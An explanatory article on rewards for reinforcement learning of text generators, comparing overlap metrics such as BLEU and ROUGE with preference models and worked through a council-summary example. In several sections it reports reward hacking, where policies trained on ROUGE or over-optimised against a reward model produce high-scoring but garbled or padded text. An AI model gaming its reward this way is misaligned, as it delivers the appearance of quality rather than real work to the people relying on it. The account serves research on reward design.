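# Reference-free rewards for text generation, built from preference, faithfulness and fluency

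## Scoring generated text with and without a reference

In reinforcement learning for language models, a reward is a number that rates a generated text, and training adjusts the model so that its texts earn higher rewards. A scoring program can calculate the reward by comparing the text with a reference, which is an example of a good answer. A reference-free reward uses only the text and the material the model was given. For summaries, translations and other writing with many acceptable versions, such a reward can include judgements of whether a reader would prefer the text, whether the source supports it, and whether its language is well-formed.

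### Copying examples and scoring attempts

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. A program draws a token according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats until the text ends. The probability of the whole text is the product of the drawn tokens' probabilities. The model therefore gives each possible output a probability for a given input, and in reinforcement learning such a rule is called a policy. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) gives an article of up to 1,000 words as a typical input and a 100-word summary as a typical output.

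Developers can improve a policy through supervised training. They collect inputs paired with references, feed the model each reference word by word, and at every position raise the probability of the word that comes next. This teaches the model the form of an answer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows what a model produces before this training. Given the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B supplies George W. Bush and then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and a note on the calendar.

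Copying has its limits, though, and a small case brings them out. Suppose the input is this sentence from a newspaper:

> The city council voted 7 to 4 on Tuesday against the harbour plan.

An editor has summarised it in one line, which serves as the reference:

> The council did not approve the plan.

Supervised training raises the probability of "The" as the first word, then of "council" after "The", and so on. A summary that opened with "Councillors" could be just as good, but probabilities add up to one, so raising the probability of "The" leaves less for every other opening, and the procedure doesn't distinguish good alternatives from bad ones. The model also always continues from the editor's words during training, whereas in use it continues from its own, mistakes included. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) gives the usual name for this mismatch, exposure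 bias, and adds that people later judge these models by measures other than the one supervised training optimises.

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, produces several outputs, a scoring program grades each one as a whole, and an update makes the better ones more likely. Nobody has to write the ideal answer beforehand, as long as some person or program can recognise a good one, which is often easier. Ziegler and colleagues had in mind tasks where only human judgement can tell a good result from a bad one. Because training depends on the score, the policy will learn the wrong behaviour if the score rewards it.

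### Two kinds of reward

Let $x$ stand for the input, $y$ for the output and $y^*$ for the reference. A reference-based reward is then a function

$$r(x, y, y^*)$$

and a reference-free reward is a function

$$r(x, y).$$

In the council case, $x$ is the newspaper sentence, $y^*$ is the editor's line, and $y$ is what the policy writes. In *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki (2025) call $x$ the context, $y$ the hypothesis and $y^*$ the reference, and note that translation researchers call reference-free scoring "quality estimation".

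Both functions are widely used. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, point out that they belong to two different standard branches of training. When developers train a model on mathematics, a program checks each answer against a known solution, so the reward depends on the reference $y^*$. When they train a model on human or AI feedback to be a better assistant, the scorer typically sees only the request and the response. A reference suits mathematics because a correct number is correct however the model reached it. In prose, as Ito and colleagues observe, the same information can take many forms, none of them necessarily better than the rest, and a single reference records just one.

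The definitions depend only on what the scorer reads when it scores a text, so a scorer trained on references can still be reference-free. Its training data might, for instance, label human-written texts "good" and damaged copies of them "bad". *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) uses a reward that may look borderline. The reward takes in only a post and a summary, but the researchers shifted its scale so that the reference summaries in their dataset had an average score of zero. This is still $r(x, y)$, because the shift moves all scores by the same amount and gives the scorer no example to compare with.

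A function also need not use every input it is given. The classic overlap metrics BLEU and ROUGE, which count words shared with a reference, ignore $x$. A fluency check can also ignore $x$ and look only at $y$, but it does only part of the job of $r(x, y)$. A score like this, for one property of the text, is a sub-reward. Developers have to combine several sub-rewards into one reward, and according to Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, they generally add them up.

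### The other "reference"

The word "reference" also has an unrelated meaning in this field. A *reference model* is a frozen copy of the policy, usually from just before reinforcement learning began, rather than an example answer. It is used to compute the KL penalty, named after Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The trainer subtracts from the reward an amount that grows as the policy's probabilities drift away from those of the frozen copy. This keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the score is still trustworthy, making it harder to gain reward from the score's mistakes.

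Ziegler and colleagues write the result as

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\rho$ the frozen copy and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. No $y^*$ appears, so a reward with a KL penalty can be as reference-free as one without.

The penalty can also act as a fluency sub-reward when the stated reward lacks one. In one of their experiments, the policy continued passages from books, and the reward was a classifier's estimate that the text was positive in tone. Without the penalty, they write, the policy would end up producing incoherent continuations, and they found that letting it move further from the frozen copy raised the reward but made the text less natural. When they turned to human judgements of style, they explicitly relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. The chapter on reinforcement learning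 in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that many recipes for training reasoning models now switch the penalty off. That seems a reasonable risk when the reward is an exact check on a number, but when the reward is a learned judgement of prose, something else has to keep the text fluent.

### One training step

Suppose the policy receives the newspaper sentence and produces three summaries.

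- **Candidate A:** "The council did approve the plan."
- **Candidate B:** "Councillors rejected the proposal."
- **Candidate C:** "Plan the approve not did council the."

The scorer gives each a number. The trainer takes the mean of the three and subtracts it from every score, and the difference is the *advantage* of that output, meaning how much better it did than its siblings. Then comes the update. For each output there is a direction in which to nudge the model's internal numbers, written $\theta$, so as to make that output more probable. The trainer moves in that direction in proportion to the advantage $A$:

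$$\Delta\theta \propto A \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The trainer makes the output more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. It then repeats this with other inputs, often for thousands of batches.

Candidate A is fluent but unfaithful, since the source reports the opposite. Candidate C has all seven words of the editor's summary, including the crucial "not", but isn't fluent. Candidate B is true and reads well, but shares only the word "the" with the reference. A sensible reward should therefore raise B and lower the other two. The table shows the results for simple scores, with the advantage in brackets. The overlap score is the share of a candidate's words that occur in the reference. The faithfulness score is 1 for anything that does not contradict the source, so a lenient checker could well give C a 1.

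| Reward | A (false) | B (reworded) | C (scrambled) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap only | 1 (+0.25) | 0.25 (−0.50) | 1 (+0.25) |
| Fluency only | 1 (+0.33) | 1 (+0.33) | 0 (−0.67) |
| Faithfulness only | 0 (−0.67) | 1 (+0.33) | 1 (+0.33) |
| Fluency plus faithfulness | 1 (−0.33) | 2 (+0.67) | 1 (−0.33) |

Word overlap ranks the one good summary, B, below a false one, A, and a jumbled one. Fluency alone scores A as highly as B, and faithfulness alone does not penalize the jumbled summary. Of these scores, only the sum of fluency and faithfulness singles out B. A judge choosing the summary they preferred might also pick B, provided they checked the source before A's fluency swayed them.

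### GRPO

With one refinement, this procedure is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning in *DeepSeekMath*. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), gets its baseline from a second network trained to predict the reward. That network is typically about as large as the policy and takes a lot of memory. GRPO replaces its prediction with the group's mean reward. Shao and colleagues sampled 64 outputs per question, and their model's accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the competition-level MATH set. Wolfe, in *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, calls it the most common optimiser for training open reasoning models. Researchers have also applied it to ordinary writing, for example in *Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization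 for Text Generation* (2026).

The refinement is to divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)},$$

where $G$ is the number of outputs in the group. Every word of an output then receives the same $A_i$. Candidate A goes wrong by leaving out a single word, but the update lowers all six of the words it does contain.

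The formula compares each output only with the others in its group, so a scorer's absolute level doesn't matter. The scorer does need to tell the outputs apart, and *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) explains why for groups of sixteen answers marked right or wrong. If all sixteen get the same mark, each mark equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the input contributes nothing to the update.

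Dividing by the standard deviation can exaggerate small differences between scores. Scores of 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51 produce the same advantages as scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. This hardly comes up with a pass-or-fail reward, but a learned scorer of prose will often give similar summaries slightly different scores for no good reason, and GRPO magnifies those differences. Some later variants subtract the mean but skip the division. Liu and colleagues name Dr. GRPO and DeepSeek-V3.2 among them.

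### Metrics and reward models

The scoring programs come from two research communities. One builds evaluation metrics to measure how good a finished system is, and the other builds reward models to train a system. Gehrmann argues that both are doing the same job, since metrics and reward models each take in generated text and return a quality score meant to agree with human judgement. At first the same programs served both purposes, as researchers in the 2010s used existing overlap metrics as rewards for translation, captioning and summarisation. Learning from human feedback then came from game playing and robotics with its own vocabulary, and its early papers on language made little use of existing metrics.

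To measure how far evaluation metrics and reward modelling have drifted apart, Gehrmann gathered up to 300 papers per field for each year from 2021 to 2025, with roughly 10,000 citations per field per year. A citation counted towards evaluation if the cited title or abstract contained "metric", and towards reward modelling if it contained "reward", "reinforcement" or "policy". Less than 10% of citations went from one field to the other, while almost 40% stayed within reward modelling and 15 to 20% within evaluation metrics. The keyword test is crude, but "metric" appears in many abstracts that have little to do with evaluation research, so if anything the count probably overstates citations between the fields.

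The separation has led research on reward models to overlook useful translation metrics, as Gehrmann shows on a benchmark that tests whether a model can pick the better of two translations. The paper introducing the benchmark concluded from its harder half that reward models needed more sophisticated methods, but it had not tested any translation metric. Gehrmann ran CometKiwi, a 2022 metric that reads the source and the translation without a reference and is tiny by current standards. It chose correctly 86% of the time on English-to-Chinese, against 80% for GPT-4o, and 68% against 61% on English-to-German. It did much worse on translations into English (59% against 77% for Chinese-to-English), so it is no general replacement for a large model. Still, a better scorer for the two pairs from English had been available since 2022.

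Gehrmann, however, does not want the fields to merge because, by Goodhart's law, a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. After a policy has been trained for thousands of updates to raise a metric's score, a further rise in that score is poor evidence that the writing has improved, and the developers need another way to check.

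## Overlap with a reference as the reward

Counting shared words is the simplest way to turn a reference into a reward, but in the council example it ranked the one good summary last. BLEU and ROUGE, the standard overlap metrics for translation and summarisation, also count shared phrases and take length into account. This corrects some of the ranking, but not the most important part.

### BLEU

Both metrics count *n-grams*, runs of $n$ consecutive words. "The council" is a 2-gram, or bigram. In 2002, Papineni, Roukos and colleagues proposed *BLEU* as a cheap substitute for human judges of machine translation. The principle was that a translation is better the closer it is to a professional one. They began with precision, the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in a reference.

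Plain precision is easy to inflate. Against the reference "The cat is on the mat", a candidate made of the word "the" seven times would score 7 out of 7. BLEU therefore gives an n-gram credit only as many times as it occurs in a single reference, which brings this candidate down to 2 out of 7. Very short candidates are another problem, since the two words "of the" can have perfect precision against a long sentence. The usual cure is to measure recall as well, meaning the share of the reference that the candidate recovers. But Papineni and colleagues wanted to use several references at once, and a candidate that recovered the wording of all of them might read "I always invariably perpetually do". They chose a brevity penalty instead:

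$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot \exp\left(\frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4} \log p_n\right), \qquad \text{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

Here $p_n$ is the n-gram precision, $c$ is the length of the candidate and $r$ is the length of the closest reference. The exponential term is the geometric mean of the four precisions, so the score is zero if any of them is zero.

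Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU to score whole test sets, where a zero hardly ever occurs. They wrote in a footnote that BLEU need only match human judgement on average, and that scores for individual sentences would often be wrong. For instance, BLEU heavily penalizes a system that writes "East Asian economy" if every reference has "economy of East Asia". Across 500 sentences, such errors largely cancel out. The BLEU scores of five translators, three of them machines, had a correlation of 0.99 with the ratings of native English speakers. A reward has to score outputs one at a time, so the errors don't average out in the same way.

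### ROUGE

Two years later Lin, in *ROUGE*, adapted the idea to summaries and put recall first. ROUGE-N is the share of the reference's n-grams that the summary contains. Many later papers combine this recall $R$ with the precision $P$ into one number, called F1:

$$R = \frac{\text{matching n-grams}}{\text{n-grams in the reference}}, \qquad P = \frac{\text{matching n-grams}}{\text{n-grams in the candidate}}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

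ROUGE-1 counts the single words a candidate shares with the reference, and ROUGE-2 counts the shared bigrams. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. In Lin's example, the reference is "police killed the gunman". The candidates "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" tie on ROUGE-2 because each shares only the bigram "the gunman" with the reference, although the second reverses the meaning. ROUGE-L gives the first 0.75 and the second 0.5.

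### Scores for the council example

The reference is "The council did not approve the plan." All six words of candidate A, "The council did approve the plan", occur in the seven-word reference, so its precision is 1, its recall is 6/7 and its ROUGE-1 F1 is about 0.92. Four of its five bigrams are among the reference's six, so its ROUGE-2 F1 is about 0.73. The other rows are calculated the same way, ignoring capitals and full stops.

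| Score | A (false) | B (reworded) | C (scrambled) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 F1 | 0.92 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| ROUGE-2 F1 | 0.73 | 0 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| BLEU | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BLEU, smoothed | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.26 |

ROUGE-1 ignores word order, so the scrambled text gets full marks. Matching bigrams or longer sequences catches the scrambling, but the true summary (B), "Councillors rejected the proposal", still scores below the false one (A) on every row where their scores differ. Changing $n$ can't fix this, because A is wrong only by a single missing word, while B is correct but uses different words from the reference.

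The BLEU row shows why BLEU works poorly on single sentences. Because A omits "not", even it shares no four-word sequence with the reference. All three candidates therefore score zero and would give GRPO no training signal. Programs that apply BLEU to single texts smooth it to avoid this problem. The last row adds one to the numerator and denominator of each precision, and with this smoothing, the false summary scores highest.

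ChrF compares runs of characters instead of words, so "Councillors" earns some credit for containing "council". *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) drops exact matching. It uses a language model to turn each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that depends on the word's context. It then pairs every word with the most similar word in the other text and averages the similarities to get a precision, a recall and an F1. In the paper's example, the reference is "people like foreign cars", and BLEU gives "people like visiting places abroad" a higher score than "consumers prefer imported cars". BERTScore is meant to prevent this kind of error. It should help B too, since "proposal" is close to "plan", but it would probably still give A a high score, because six of the reference's seven words have a near-perfect match in A.

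### Training on ROUGE and BLEU in the 2010s

According to Gehrmann, training models on these metrics usually led to reward hacking, in which the models produced text that scored very well but was not fluent.

The clearest example is *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, in which Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained a news summarisation model in three ways: by teaching it to reproduce reference summaries, by reinforcement learning with ROUGE-L as the reward, and by a mixture of both. During reinforcement learning, the model wrote one summary by sampling and another by always taking the most probable word. The update made the sampled summary more likely if it had the higher ROUGE-L. For 100 articles, five human raters scored each summary from 1 to 10 without knowing which model had written it.

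| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Raters found the model with the best ROUGE scores by far the least readable, and also worse at picking out what mattered. One of its summaries, of a report on the Bahrain Grand Prix, starts well and then breaks up into "To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." It scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, against 41.58 for the supervised model's summary of the same article. A stray common word may match something in the reference, and ROUGE doesn't penalize broken sentences. When Paulus and colleagues tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries nearly always ran to the maximum length and often stopped abruptly. The paper's abstract nonetheless highlights the least readable model's overall score, 41.16.

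The mixture worked because the supervised part supplied the fluency that ROUGE doesn't measure. Pasunuru and Bansal (2018) used the same mixture in *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*. Using ROUGE-L as the reward raised their ROUGE-L score slightly, from 36.07 to 36.66. They objected that ROUGE weighs every word equally and does not test whether a summary follows from its source, so they added a separate reward to address each problem.

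The problem was milder in translation. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reports that reinforcement learning raised BLEU on English-to-French but "barely improves the human impression" of quality. The gain was only 0.81 points after the developers combined several models, and raters compared only 500 examples, so the effect may have been too small to notice. The paper also says that BLEU and perceived quality may not match.

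BLEU can also fall while translations get better. *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (2021) compares BLEU as a reward with BLEURT, a neural network trained on human ratings to compare a translation with a reference. With BLEURT as the reward, BLEU fell from 30.21 to 28.94 on German-to-English and from 28.81 to 20.75 on Japanese-to-English, but human judges found that the BLEURT-trained models left out less of the meaning. Their verdicts on adequacy were uneven, and each pair of models had only 50 comparison tasks, so this is better evidence against trusting BLEU than for trusting BLEURT. According to Gehrmann, the move to metrics of meaning reduced reward hacking considerably, because piling up relevant words was no longer rewarded.

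### BLEU and human preferences

The strongest recent case for overlap comes from *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which tested BLEU on the kind of request people make of chatbots. The researchers took about 900 items, excluding ties, from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers to their own prompt and choose the better one. Chatbot Arena has no reference answers, so they had other language models write them. They then checked how often users had preferred the answer with the higher BLEU score.

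With five synthetic references, BLEU agreed with the users 74.2% of the time. A reward model with 8 billion parameters, trained on human preference data, agreed with them 76.7% of the time. The paper gives two figures for a 27-billion-parameter reward model, 75.6% in the introduction and 77.6% in the results, and the appendix does not resolve the discrepancy. On about 900 items, a rate near 75% has a standard error of roughly 1.5 percentage points, so BLEU was either level with the larger model or slightly behind it, depending on which figure is right.

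A rule that always picks the longer answer, regardless of content, agreed with users 65.1% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the rule beats chance by 15 points, compared with 24 for BLEU. BLEU does add something beyond length, and neither its precision nor its brevity penalty reached high agreement on its own.

The quality of the reference made a large difference. With a single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o, agreement was above 72%. With one from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, it was 60.9%, worse than picking the longer answer. References from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong model, gave only 69.5%. They were on average 4.5 times as long as the answers being compared, whereas Claude's were 1.6 times as long. Across the reference models, the gap in length correlated with agreement at −0.78.

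Chang and colleagues suspect that a long reference adds so many unmatched n-grams that they obscure the signal. The brevity penalty may be another reason. If one answer is 20% longer than another, its penalty factor is about 1.3 times as high when the reference is 1.6 times the length of the shorter answer, and about 2.1 times as high when the reference is 4.5 times that length. With very long references, BLEU therefore increasingly favours longer answers.

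### Training with BLEU

The ROUGE experiments showed that agreement on finished answers doesn't guarantee a good reward, so Chang and colleagues also trained models. They drew 50,000 prompts, mostly writing tasks, from Tulu 3, an open collection that supplies an answer to each prompt. People wrote 45.2% of these answers and language models wrote the rest. The researchers kept the 5,000 prompts on which the base model's answers had the lowest BLEU. They ran GRPO with groups of eight answers, using BLEU against the single Tulu 3 answer as the reward. For comparison, they also ran GRPO with the 8-billion-parameter reward model, and they ran supervised training on the same references.

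The table gives average scores over four benchmarks of chatbot requests, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. The Llama base model had already gone through a round of supervised training, because it could not handle chat prompts without it.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Supervised, as many steps as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
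| GRPO with reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| GRPO with BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |

The models clearly learned something from BLEU, since a random reward left the 7B Qwen model almost where it started, at 35.3, and made the 3B model worse, at 25.8. BLEU came close to the reward model on two of the three base models but trailed it by 2.4 points on the smaller Qwen. Most of the gap on the larger Qwen comes from the MT-Bench benchmark, where BLEU scored 70.8 and the reward model 76.8.

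The case for using BLEU as a reward instead of supervised training is weaker than the headline result suggests. One pass of supervised training takes far fewer update steps than one pass of GRPO. When Chang and colleagues equalised the steps, supervised training beat GRPO with a BLEU reward on both Qwen models and tied with it on Llama. They point out that equal steps don't mean equal work, and there may be no fair way to match two such different procedures. Still, much of the benefit seems to come from having good references, whether the policy copies them or is rewarded for resembling them.

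The choice of prompts also affected the results. In a smaller experiment with 1,000 prompts and the 7B Qwen model, training with BLEU as the reward reached 45.3 when it used the hardest prompts, 40.7 with random ones and 33.4 with the easiest, which is below the untrained model's score. Training with the reward model gave nearly the same result whether BLEU or the reward model picked the hard prompts. So a developer who wants the good BLEU result needs references for all 50,000 prompts in the pool to find the 5,000 worth using.

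None of the trained models' output degraded as the ROUGE-trained summariser's had. The larger Qwen model came to open 27.1% of its answers with "Certainly!", but under 1% of the references contain the word, so overlap can't explain the habit. The model trained on the reward model had a similar habit of opening with "Sure!". On creative tasks, BLEU training scored 66.7 and reward-model training 67.2, so rewarding resemblance to one answer did no visible harm.

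Two of the paper's co-authors compared 120 pairs of answers from the BLEU-trained and reward-model-trained versions of the larger Qwen. They had not set up the task and did not know which model had written which answer. One judged the BLEU-trained version's answer at least as good in 67.5% of pairs, the other in 52.5%. These figures include ties, so the second judge may well have preferred the reward-model-trained version's answers more often. The comparison makes a large drop in quality unlikely, but it is too small to show that the two versions are equally good.

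BLEU is also fast. SacreBLEU, an efficient implementation, scored one answer in 0.0008 seconds, while the 8-billion-parameter reward model took 0.0393 seconds, nearly 50 times as long. The training runs used a slower BLEU implementation that took 0.0048 seconds. One run scored about 40,000 answers, which would take the reward model about 26 minutes and the slower BLEU about 3. The larger advantage is that nobody has to train a reward model or keep it in memory.

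### Why BLEU does better on long answers

Chang and colleagues credit their success to stronger base models, better references and better training algorithms. A modern base model seldom writes anything as garbled as Candidate C in the council example, so it no longer has to learn fluency from scratch through the reward.

Several references give a good answer more chances to match. Suppose a second editor had written "Councillors rejected the proposal". ROUGE takes the best score over all references, so B would rise from 0.18 to 1.00 and overtake A's 0.92. If the second editor had written "The council voted against the harbour plan", B would have stayed at 0.18. Extra references help only if they cover the wordings that the policy uses, and five strong models cover more of them than one editor does. On Chatbot Arena, agreement rose as Chang and colleagues added references, up to five. In training,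 one good reference was enough, as the Tulu 3 answers alone gave an average of 45.3 and five references gave 44.2.

Long answers restore the averaging that Papineni and colleagues relied on. A 300-word answer contains hundreds of n-grams, so accidents of wording matter less. Two long answers of different quality also tend to differ in many places. One Arena user asked for the world population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English. The better answer matched the reference in both format (the language labels) and fact (the figure of 6.1 billion) and had a BLEU of 0.18, while an answer with the wrong figure had 0.10.

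Those scores are low in absolute terms, but that is not a problem in GRPO. The eight answers in a group come from the same policy and probably share much of their style, so more of the difference between them comes from content. The council candidates also formed a group, but A and B differed in wording far more than one would expect from eight samples of one model, and that outweighed the difference in truth.

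BLEU is less sensitive to a single wrong word when answers are long. If a 300-word answer copies its reference exactly except for one missing "not", its BLEU is still about 0.99. BLEU can therefore favour answers that are more accurate overall but miss a single reversal that ruins one of them. The factual results in *BLEUBERI* are consistent with this. An automatic checker split the answers of the larger Qwen models into claims and looked each one up on the web. The BLEU-trained model scored highest on two of three question sets, by 2.0 and 3.7 points over the reward-model version, and the two were level on the third. These scores are averages over thousands of claims, so they can't be used to judge whether a particular sentence is true.

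### Mathematics, long references and combined scores

On a larger set of 18,219 Arena items, BLEU came closest to the reward models on writing and code and did poorly on mathematics and reasoning. Equivalent formulas can look quite different, and BLEU's tokenizer may handle equations badly. Checking the final answer, as developers already do for mathematics, avoids both problems.

Long references hurt performance more in training than in the agreement test. With Gemini's answers as references, the 7B Qwen model averaged 34.6, about the same as with no training. It averaged 42.4 with Claude's answers, 42.9 with those of OpenAI's o4-mini, and 41.9 even with those of the small Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Gemini's references averaged 670 tokens, but the Qwen model could write at most 512 during training, so it could not match that length. A developer choosing a model to write references should therefore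 consider the length of its answers as well as its strength.

Chang and colleagues also combined BLEU with a reward model. They standardized each score by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, then averaged the two. With one Claude reference, the combination agreed with users more often than BLEU or the reward model did alone, which suggests that the two metrics are wrong in different cases. Using the combination as a training reward, however, brought no gain. On the 1,000 hardest prompts, the combination averaged 43.9, the reward model 44.1 and BLEU 45.3. Differences this small may be noise, but they are no evidence that closer agreement with users made the combination a better training reward.

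## Preference as a sub-reward

The reward models that Chang and colleagues compared with BLEU are preference models. A preference model takes an input and an output and returns a score. Developers train it to give higher scores to the outputs people prefer. In a composed reward, it can represent overall quality, including properties that nobody thought to measure separately.

### From choices to scores

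A judge who compares two outputs only picks the better one, whereas training needs a number for each. The usual link between the two is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It assumes that every output has a score $r$ and that the scores determine how often a judge picks each output:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

The left-hand side is the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose a preference model scores the two summaries in the council example, giving 1.5 to the true one, B, and 0.5 to the false one, A. The gap is 1, and $1/(1 + e^{-1})$ is 0.73, so the model predicts that a judge will choose B 73% of the time. A gap of 0 would give 50%, and a gap of 3 would give 95%.

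To train the model, developers collect pairs in which a judge chose $y_w$ over $y_l$, and look for the scores that make those choices most probable. The probability of all the choices together is a product of terms $\sigma(r_w - r_l)$. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns it into a loss to minimise:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)\right]$$

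The loss is $-\log 0.73$, or 0.31, if the judge chooses B, and $-\log 0.27$, or 1.31, if the judge chooses A. The gradient of the loss with respect to the score gap has a magnitude of one minus the probability that the model gave to the actual choice. This is 0.27 for B and 0.73 for A, so the unexpected choice moves the scores about 2.7 times as much as the expected one.

The loss depends only on the difference between two outputs' rewards. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein et al., 2026) points out that comparisons therefore determine the reward only up to a constant for each prompt, so adding 10 to the reward of every summary of one article changes no prediction. This is harmless in GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean, but it means a developer can't safely set one cutoff, such as "reject anything below zero", for all inputs.

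### Ratings and comparisons in 2019

People can also rate each output on a scale, and the developer then trains the model to predict the ratings by minimising the squared error. Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) tried both methods in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, which brought learned reference-free rewards to summarisation. They used an existing collection of 500 news articles with five summaries each, four by machines and one by a person. Five crowd workers had rated each summary −1, 0 or 1 for overall quality. Böhm and colleagues used the average rating as the target for the squared-error loss. For the comparison loss, they formed all ten pairs of each article's five summaries and noted which summary in each pair had the higher average.

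The table shows how well each score ranked summaries that the model had not trained on. The correlation is Spearman's, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. A summary counted as good if its average rating was at least 0.5 and it was one of the two best in its set of five.

| Score | Needs a reference | Correlation with ratings | Share of its "good" picks that were good |
|---|---|---|---|
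| ROUGE-1 | yes | 0.290 | 39.2% |
| ROUGE-2 | yes | 0.259 | 40.8% |
| ROUGE-L | yes | 0.274 | 39.0% |
| Learned from ratings | no | 0.487 | 54.4% |
| Learned from comparisons | no | 0.505 | 55.6% |

Training on comparisons did slightly better than training on ratings here, and in all five of the other network designs that Böhm and colleagues tried. Since they derived the comparisons from the ratings, the gain comes from the loss function alone. The experiment doesn't show whether people judge texts better by comparing them than by rating them.

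In the cleanest test of the learned reward, two versions of one summariser differed only in the reward they were trained to maximise. The summariser picks sentences from the article and rephrases them, and reinforcement learning trains the picking. Three people rated its summaries of 20 articles. The average rating was 1.75 with ROUGE as the reward and 2.20 with the learned reward. The learned reward produced the higher-rated summary for 75% of the articles, and ROUGE did for 15%. ROUGE-1 was lower with the learned reward, at 39.2 compared with 40.9. The sample is small, but the direction of the results agrees with the ROUGE experiments of Paulus and colleagues.

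The summariser still depended on a reference for length, since it stopped adding sentences once it reached 1.2 times the length of the reference summary. Its summaries also contained factual errors. In one article, the boxer Pacquiao promised to be on time after his opponent Mayweather had been late, but the summary attributed the promise to Mayweather. The rephrasing step, which neither reward trained, probably introduced the mistake. But the crowd workers had rated fluency, redundancy and overall quality, not faithfulness.

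### Reddit summaries in 2020

A year later, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* applied the comparison method on a much larger scale. Researchers at OpenAI collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They trained the labellers, who agreed with the researchers 77% of the time on a subset of pairs. The researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, so many of the pairs had no obvious winner. The reward model started as a copy of a supervised summariser, with an added output that gives a single score. The researchers then trained policies on this score using PPO with a KL penalty.

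Labellers preferred the summaries of a preference-trained policy with 1.3 billion parameters to the human-written references 61% of the time. They preferred the summaries of a supervised model ten times as large to the references 43% of the time. The supervised model had learned to imitate the references, so it was unlikely to beat them.

Part of the gain came from the policies learning to write longer summaries. To correct for this, the researchers fitted a model that predicted the labellers' choices from the policy and the ratio of the two summaries' lengths, and then set the lengths equal. The preference over the references dropped by about 5 percentage points, but the 6.7-billion-parameter policy still won about 65% of the time. At that size, length explained about a third of the gap between the preference-trained and supervised models.

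The reward model favoured longer summaries more than the people it imitated did. Labellers improved summaries with small edits, and the reward model preferred the edited versions 82.8% of the time, almost as often as a separate group of people (84.1%). When the edit made the summary shorter, the reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for the people.

They also tested the effect of optimising a policy too far against the reward model. Using an earlier version of the reward model, they trained a series of policies with weaker and weaker KL penalties. At first, labellers liked the summaries more. Then the predicted preference kept rising while the actual preference fell, until higher scores went with worse summaries. The most extreme policy wrote long, poor summaries full of odd phrasing, though they still gave the rough gist of the post. Optimising for ROUGE led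 to the same problem, but summary quality peaked sooner and at a lower level.

These numbers come from small models from 2019 and 2020, so they can't be used to judge the accuracy of a current preference model. The problems with length and over-optimisation have persisted in later models.

### What judges prefer

One Reddit post in that dataset came from a bride who dreaded shopping for a dress because her mother had left when she was 14. One summary said that she had doubts about trying on dresses, which she had not quite said, and mentioned her trouble with the bridal party. The other said that she might cry and offend her future mother-in-law, which was accurate but left out most of the post. Four labellers chose the inaccurate summary and three chose the accurate one. The researchers picked this case to show the conflict between accuracy and coverage. They had told labellers to put the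 essence of the post and clarity ahead of accuracy, so choosing the inaccurate summary wasn't necessarily careless.

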